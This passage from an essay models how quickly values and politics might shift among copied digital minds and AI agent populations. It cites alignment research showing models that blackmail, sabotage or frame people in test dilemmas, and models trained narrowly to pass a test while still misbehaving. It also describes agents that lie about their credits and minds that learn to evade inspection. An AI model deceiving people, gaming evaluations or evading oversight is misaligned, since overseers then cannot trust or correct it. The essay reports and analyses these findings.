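With σ at 30% and d at 1%, that is 7,200 clerk-days, or 72 days for the 100 strict clerks. If the types differed by 10%, the insurer would have its answer within a day. Selection can also happen without measurement. If minds had to use their earnings to rent hardware, those who earned too little would stop running.

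Some results take years to appear, however many clerks the insurer watches. Strict clerks might save money every day but also cause lawsuits that take two years to reach a verdict. If they had a 1% advantage in each daily round of copying, they would make up 94% of all clerks by the first verdict. Frequent copying therefore spreads traits that bring quick gains, even if they are ruinous later.

Bostrom and Shulman warn in their list of propositions that unregulated evolution would override the values of governments and electorates with "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run". They don't model how this would happen, but the insurer's lawsuits illustrate one way. A government that wanted to prevent it could require owners to wait for the slower results before copying a mind widely.

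The pace of change also depends on who controls copying. If thousands of competing owners each copy whichever minds earn them most, nobody chooses the overall mix of minds. A single licensing office could freeze that mix or change it overnight. Hanson says that regulating copying would take strong global coordination and surveillance, which would be hard to manage. Bostrom and Shulman are more hopeful about surveillance. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a private computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and discard its memory of everything else.

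Minds might also refuse to be copied. In a passage from *The Age of Em* on Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough ems will agree to copying and that they won't organise to avoid competing with one another. Copying then makes even the most skilled ems as plentiful as any other kind. But a few willing minds could be enough, because minds that refused would never multiply. Willingness to be copied would therefore probably be a larger advantage than any skill. Bostrom and Shulman worry that if employers wanted unusually compliant workers, one such mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass.

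### Where new differences come from

Selection also requires variation. In the formula, the share p doesn't change if it starts at 0% or 100%. A thousand exact copies of one clerk will have the same values whichever ones the insurer chooses, unless something makes them differ.

In the scenario of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, most of the original differences between people disappear at the start. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson predicts that strong competition will make most ems copies of the thousand humans best suited to em jobs, about one living person in eight million. He expects them to be focused workaholics, as able as Olympic medallists or heads of state, and more often married and religious than people today. If such people also have little patience with those who don't work, em society would begin with that attitude without anyone having argued for it. This first selection could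 change values more than any later one.

After that, new differences would have to come from experience, retraining or editing. Copies of the same em begin to diverge as soon as they have different experiences. But most ems in Hanson's scenario are "spurs", copies that someone makes for a task of perhaps an hour and then usually deletes. A spur may learn something that changes its outlook, but that change is lost unless someone saves the spur. A society could make and delete billions of spurs without its values changing.

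Training matters more, because many copies can inherit its results. Hanson expects employers to want trainees to vary widely and workers to vary little, so that they can try many ways of training someone and copy the best result. If skill is normally distributed among 100 trainees, the best will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Employers would also copy that trainee's opinions. If 30 of the 100 trainees thought that humans had too many legal privileges, and this view was unrelated to skill, there would be a 30% chance that every worker copied from the best trainee would share it. A value can therefore spread through a whole profession by luck in a single round of training and copying.

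According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, employers would copy particularly successful teams whole. A team member with unusual values could then be copied many times because their colleagues were good at their jobs. Employers would also remove some differences. Hanson expects them to replace depressed or lovesick ems with saved versions from before the trouble started, which would delete whatever the ems had learned from it.

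Hanson thinks editing would add little at first, because brains are so complex and poorly understood that people could make only a limited set of useful tweaks. He still imagines about a thousand of them. If each worked on each of a thousand scanned people, employers could choose among a million variants before any of them had a new experience. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will be able to reprogram digital minds' goals directly, which would supply as much variation as anyone wanted.

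### Mass-produced voters

Elections give people a reason to copy minds for their opinions alone. In a country of ten million voters that splits 52% to 48%, the losing side needs just over 400,000 more votes. With enough rented computers, it could start that many loyal copies on the morning of the election and delete them in the evening. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote.

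Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. A voter with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so nobody could gain votes by copying. They argue that humans would adopt a rule like this if they could duplicate themselves, so the rule need not discriminate against digital minds.

Hanson proposes weighting votes by speed, which he considers feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Since the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, this would in effect allocate votes by computing power. Ten slow copies would have no more say than one fast mind that used the same hardware, but whoever rented more hardware would have more votes. If eight billion humans lived among 100 billion ems, humans would have 7% of the votes under an equal franchise, but only 0.008% if votes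 followed speed and all the ems ran at s = 1,000.

Without such rules, the losing party could make copies too and reverse a political swing as quickly as it had happened. Mass-produced voters would lead to frequent changes of power and law, while selection in the workplace would move values slowly in one direction.

### Successors whose values somebody chooses

MacAskill expects the ability to design minds to have the opposite effect. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he argues that values have changed partly because children do not inherit exactly their parents' values. Once most new beings are AI systems, their makers can choose what those systems prefer, and values can pass unchanged from each generation to the next. A dictator would not need to spy on a population designed never to rebel. MacAskill worries that careful design could also entrench the prevailing morality in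 democracies, if moral progress depends on newcomers whose views nobody has fixed too firmly.

The selection equation shows how good the designers' control would have to be. Imagine that they want all minds to honour human pensions, but that minds which don't care about pensions have an advantage a in each round. Inspectors find and delete a share d of these indifferent minds every round. Their odds then change each round by a factor of

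(1 + a) × (1 − d)

Indifferent minds become rarer if d, the share of them that inspectors catch each round, is greater than a / (1 + a), where a is their advantage. Inspectors need to catch about 1% of them each round if the advantage is 1%, and about 9% if it is 10%. Suppose the advantage is 1% and inspectors catch 5% of indifferent minds each round. If flawed training also made one new mind in a thousand indifferent every round, about 2.5% of the population would be indifferent in the long run.

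So MacAskill's argument requires inspections that keep working, but not perfect copying. If indifferent minds learned to pass the test, d would fall to zero and they would spread as fast as the strict clerks. The argument also requires designers to be free to put their values before performance, and competition makes that harder unless power is concentrated.

### AI models as generations

AI companies already try to choose each new model's values. Anthropic's Claude went from version 4 in May 2025 to version 5.2 by December 2026, with at least four versions in between. A new version therefore arrived every four months or less on average, while a human generation lasts about 75 times as long.

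Anthropic's written account of Claude's values changed less than the models did. *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It keeps almost everything from an earlier text known as the "soul document" but is more than twice as long. Anthropic uses it in training and warns that Claude's outputs might not always match it.

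Such texts can affect a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of their values before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given the same training in good behaviour could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents described. Designers could use this to choose a successor's values, but a revised document could also change those values in ways nobody intended.

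Anthropic has also studied how far such training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.

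Training worked better still with examples in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues needed only 3 million tokens of this advice to match the effect of 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted when the team trained models further.

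These results support MacAskill, but others from the same work show the weakness of inspections. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. An inspector who relied on the original test would have approved the model, even though it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so inspectors have less to read. Anthropic (2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, attributes recent incidents partly to two traits it did not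 choose: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Control is improving where designers can measure what they want. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Designers could probably use such agents to stop the drift of any value they had a good test for, but values they had not thought to test could still drift.

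Later models can also inherit judgement from earlier ones, and might inherit faults that no one has noticed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and then revised the advice that Kutasov and colleagues used for training. The researchers selected Sonnet over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus misbehaved more in the tests. When they left out the final revision, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

Even so, model versions are a poor stand-in for generations. Human generations replace one another gradually, so old and young live alongside each other and argue for decades. But a company can move nearly all its users to a new model within weeks. It doesn't have to wait for a small advantage to add up over hundreds of releases, which would take about 300 years at the recent pace.

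Companies also don't replace models mainly because of the models' values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current language models pretty well aligned, but his favourite is probably Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. Anthropic has since released many models that are more capable. If his judgement is right, selection for ability has not reliably favoured the model with the best values.

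Human cohorts differ largely because they grew up in different, unplanned circumstances. Successive models probably learn from much of the same human writing, and when a company notices an unwanted difference, it tries to train it away. The record of Claude's versions is therefore evidence of how well one company can steer its models over a year and a half, but it isn't evidence of how the values of a society of digital minds would change over many generations without steering.

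### Whether selection would protect humans

Caplan argues in his Econlib review that employers would choose docile ems. That selection could make humans safer, but only while those giving the orders wanted to protect them. A docile clerk at an insurer, for example, would reject more claims if the insurer wanted that. Hanson expects ems to hold most management jobs, so the orders might often come from other ems.

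How fast selection changes the values of digital minds depends heavily on how much of their earnings they give up to respect human interests. If owners copied minds daily in proportion to each mind's earnings, and honouring human claims took 10% of those earnings, minds that ignored the claims would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about three months. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that would leave humans just 0.01% of all resources, which astronomical growth could still make a very large amount. If honouring human claims took only 0.01% of a mind's earnings, the same change would take 250 years.

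Growth could also make a fixed promise cheaper to keep. Suppose human pensions at first take 1% of what digital minds earn, and their total cost stays the same while the economy doubles every month, as Hanson expects. With daily rounds of copying and selection, minds that ignored the pensions would go from 1% of the population to about 1.5%, then almost stop spreading because they would have little advantage left. With hourly rounds, they would reach 99% within three months, before the pensions' share of earnings had fallen far enough to stop them. A promise of a fixed share of output would never get cheaper in this way.

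Laws can reverse the advantage. Suppose ignoring human claims saves a mind 1% of its earnings, but a court catches it in one round out of 50 and fines it 60% of a round's earnings. The fines average 1.2% of its earnings, so minds that respect the claims earn slightly more, and selection supports the norm. The courts would need protection from selection too, since people might be more willing to pay for copies of judges who convicted profitable minds less often. Bostrom and Shulman suggest enforcing laws with exact copies of minds committed to, for example, minority rights. In another paper, they go further and suggest creating a supermajority of minds who want to uphold such protections and would design their successors to want the same.

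A city that kept these rules would still have to compete with cities that didn't. But one city can't reassign another's computers without conquering it, so peaceful competition between cities would work more slowly than selection among an insurer's clerks. If a city without the rules grew 1% more each month than a city with them, its share of their combined economy would take 77 years to rise from 1% to 99%.

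## What past speed-ups and today's AI agent populations show

No city of competing digital minds exists yet, so nobody can measure how fast its politics would change. But people have already made one part of politics, sending messages, about a thousand times faster. More recently, researchers have watched groups of AI agents settle on conventions, post on a social network and pass laws. The speed-up in messaging and the studies of AI agents are both imperfect tests of whether faster exchange brings proportionally faster change.

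### Politics before and after the telegraph

In January 1815, British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their governments had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news was still at sea. By the 1860s, steamships had cut the time for news to cross the Atlantic to about ten days. The first lasting telegraph cable, which opened in 1866, cut it to minutes. A message that took ten minutes by cable arrived 1,440 times faster than by steamship, a little more than the working figure of s = 1,000.

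British governments did not change faster after the cable. The office of prime minister changed hands 29 times between 1766 and 1865, and 29 times between 1866 and 1965. If turnover had risen in proportion to the cable's speed-up, the office would have changed hands more than 400 times a year. Between 1966 and 2024 it changed hands 13 times, a slightly slower rate than before, despite television and the internet.

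Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compiled a record of national constitutions since 1789 and found that the average one lasted 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years since then. This is less than a twofold speed-up, and part of it may come from the many states that became independent in the twentieth century. Countries with the same means of communication differ far more in how often they replace their constitutions. The United States still has the constitution it ratified in 1788, while Ecuador, independent since 1830, has had about twenty.

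Revolutions don't seem to spread faster either. In 1848, when most news travelled by train and horse, 18 days passed between the fall of the French king and the resignation of Metternich in Vienna. In 2011, with satellite television and Facebook, 28 days passed between the flight of Tunisia's president and the resignation of Egypt's. The political scientist Kurt Weyland argues that revolutions spread more slowly in the twentieth century than in 1848 because people had come to rely on party and union leaders, who weighed their chances before acting.

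All this counts against the idea that politics speeds up in proportion to faster messages, but it is much weaker evidence about faster minds. The Trent crisis, in the last years before the transatlantic cable, shows why. In November 1861, an American warship stopped the British mail steamer Trent and seized two Confederate envoys. Britain threatened war, and Lincoln's cabinet agreed to release the men 48 days after the seizure. For about 36 of those days, one side or the other was waiting for news to cross the ocean. A cable would have left roughly 12 days of arguing and deciding, making the crisis only four times as fast. If the two governments had also thought at s = 1,000, those 12 days would have shrunk to about 17 minutes.

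### Attention sped up more than opinion

Public attention shows a clearer speed-up. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, tracked the 50 most used hashtags hour by hour in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for 17.5 hours on average in 2013 and for 11.9 hours in 2016, so topics replaced one another about 1.5 times as fast. The use of top hashtags rose and fell more steeply but peaked no higher, while the weekly number of tweets containing them doubled.

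Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found the same speed-up in phrases from a century of books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit discussions. Citations of physics papers and visits to Wikipedia articles hardly sped up. They suggest that people's reasons for seeking knowledge depend less on what is popular.

Their explanation is a model in which people copy whatever is popular, tire of it and move on. For a single topic, if people produce and consume content at the same rate r, its popularity at a time t after the peak is

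popularity = 2K × e^(−rt) / (1 + e^(−rt))²

where K sets the height of the peak. Time appears only in the product r × t, so doubling r takes the topic through the same rise and fall in half the time. For topics of conversation, then, the model implies exactly what the proportional claim says. Fast minds would write, read and get bored a thousand times as fast as people do, and a hashtag that now lasts 11.9 hours would last 43 seconds.

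Opinion change has not sped up as much as attention has. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's capacity to communicate grew by 28% a year over two decades. Even American acceptance of same-sex relations, one of the fastest changes of opinion on record, rose only about 40% faster between 2002 and 2018 than between 1991 and 2002. At 28% a year, communication capacity would have grown about 28-fold between the midpoints of those two periods.

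In a statement republished by the Bernstein Network, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues say their data show only that collective attention is narrowing, and leave open how this affects individuals. A person can follow ten scandals a week instead of five and still vote for the same party.

### Rosa's slow politics and Hanson's ranking

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa thinks that politics no longer keeps pace with the rest of society. He argues that technology, social life and everyday routines speed one another up, but democratic decisions still take time because citizens have to form opinions, organise and bargain. Elise Morrison summarises his argument in *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas. Progressives used to want faster change and conservatives slower change, but Rosa saw these roles starting to reverse. He concludes that "it has become politically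 impossible to plan and shape society over time". Morrison adds that impatient voters push governments to act on too little information, withdraw their trust sooner and come to see parliaments and courts as obstacles.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues write that social acceleration "lacks a strong empirical foundation", and their own study provides evidence only for attention. Rosa may also overstate how slow democratic politics has to be, since much of the usual delay comes from rules and habits that people can set aside when they want to. In March 2020, for example, the British Parliament took six days to pass a long law giving the government emergency powers against Covid-19.

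Even if Rosa is right about human societies, his theory doesn't imply that fast digital minds would have slow politics. He describes a mismatch that arises because machines sped up and voters didn't, but digital voters would speed up too. His theory applies much better to humans living alongside digital minds.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Big Institution Changes by 2075*, Hanson informally compares how much Western institutions and policies changed in each fifty-year period of the last three centuries. He has ChatGPT and a panel of seven language models rank the six periods by amount of change. Respondents to his poll gave the period from 2025 to 2075 a 56% chance of ranking above the second-ranked of the six. The chance would be 29% if all orderings were equally likely, so the respondents expect unusually large changes.

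This is weak evidence about pace. A ranking shows which period had more change but not how much more, so the top period might have had twice or fifty times as much change as the bottom one. The models probably also repeat what historians have chosen to emphasise. The forecasts also disagree. The median language-model forecast is that 12 of the 32 specific reforms Hanson lists will happen, while his poll gives a 74% chance that no more than seven will. Hanson, who has spent much of his career analysing possible reforms, says he has found it frustrating that so few have happened.

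### Agents that agree and then stop changing

AI agents are closer to the case of fast minds in one way, because software produces both the messages and the replies. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a group.

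With three of the four language models tested, the whole group settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents needed about the same number of rounds. After that, the agents kept to their letter indefinitely. If political norms worked like this, faster minds would settle them sooner, but speed would then have no further effect, as with a norm that keeps returning to a baseline.

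The agents stopped changing once they all agreed because they had no reason to try another letter. In one test, an agent that had succeeded with a letter picked it again 99.4% of the time. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose a different letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to convert the rest. Groups running on one model dropped a letter they were biased against without any of these added agents. A settled norm can therefore be fragile, and the pace of later change would depend on how often committed dissenters turn up.

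Memory and social structure also affect how quickly agents settle. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran a similar game 432 times on networks of 16 agents, each of whom could play with only three neighbours. In decentralised networks, agents who remembered ten games took longer to settle than agents who remembered two (615 rounds instead of 419), apparently because they held on to outdated experience. In more centralised and clustered networks, agents with the longer memory settled almost five times as fast (190 rounds instead of 926), without thinking any faster. These networks often settled into neighbourhoods that used different letters.

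Agreeing on a letter is very different from agreeing on a law of property. No agent is richer or safer because its group says Q instead of M, so none has a motive to reopen the question. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) adds that agents who converge may only be imitating one another, without the shared expectations that turn a habit into a norm.

### Moltbook

A much larger population appeared in January 2026 with Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers and tracked the daily average. The average shifted during the first days and then barely changed. Individual posts stayed very different from one another, and new phrases kept replacing old ones. Most agents changed their subject matter only slightly, each in its own direction,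 and the agents that posted most changed least. No agent stayed influential for long.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, saw more social life in Moltbook's first month. Of 189 larger communities, 130 had at least one recognisable convention about what to post. When advertisements for a token-trading scheme made up 96% of a day's posts, agents complained, including some in communities that the scheme had not reached. Agents' posts and comments also drifted away from their descriptions of themselves. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average fit fell from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 over its first week. This drop is not very impressive, because even the first-day fit was only slightly above the typical fit between a description and some other agent's text, which was about 0.49.

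The two studies seem to disagree about whether agents respond to approval. Feng and colleagues found that after their most popular post, agents posted more and strayed further from their self-descriptions. Li and colleagues found that agents did not move towards the kind of content that had won them votes. Both could be true if popularity makes agents more active but they don't learn from it what kind of content wins votes.

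Moltbook's agents mostly don't interact at machine speed. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual software wakes an agent every 30 minutes, and the agent then fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook and follows it step by step. The largest swings in activity came when the platform changed its instructions. A redesign in March, for example, halved the number of posts a day. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until the platform made it one of the steps.

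The agents' owners have the same kind of power. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on a file describing its personality, and very little on how other agents respond. Some agents have permission to edit that file, and a few have drifted or become hostile after doing so.

Moltbook even had a change of power when Meta bought the whole network on 10 March 2026, but *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) finds no visible break in posting or commenting around that date. Human users who disliked a new owner might have protested or left. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no real goals, no reward for taking part and no memory between sessions, although Li and colleagues do credit them with memory. With or without memory, agents with so little at stake can't show how faster digital minds would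 fight over property or votes.

### Agents that pass laws

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a company experiment with higher stakes for the agents. Ten agents lived in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. They had lasting memories, kept diaries and recorded whom they trusted. They could die if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. Any proposal that won 70% of the votes took effect, including additions to the constitution. The towns differed only in which language model ran the agents.

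| Model running the agents | Agents alive after 15 days | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 |
| A mixture of all four models | 3 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 |

The Claude agents added more articles in 15 days than Americans have added amendments in over two centuries. Ten agents who agree about nearly everything can evidently add formal rules very fast, and 98% of the votes in their town were in favour. But each town had essentially settled into one kind of society within the first week. For instance, the Gemini town stayed violent and the Claude town stayed orderly.

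The new articles are also a poor guide to how the agents behaved. All the towns had rules against deception from the start, yet agents in the Claude town falsely told others at least 18 times that they had run out of credits, the highest confirmed count in any town.

Akkil and colleagues repeated each set-up several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but their detailed figures come from one run per town. Fifteen days is also short, and ten agents running on the same model start with much the same outlook. Early settling may be specific to such small, uniform groups. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents kept building institutions and adding to a shared culture when they had to compete for survival, had limited mental capacity and could leave objects and texts for others to use.

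None of these experiments varied how fast the agents ran. Emergence World would be a good place to test this, because its agents receive live news and weather from the real New York. Someone could run the same town at normal speed and at ten times that speed, then count the laws passed per calendar day. If the faster town passed ten times as many, the rate would depend on the agents' own thinking, but if both towns passed the same number, it would more likely depend on the news.
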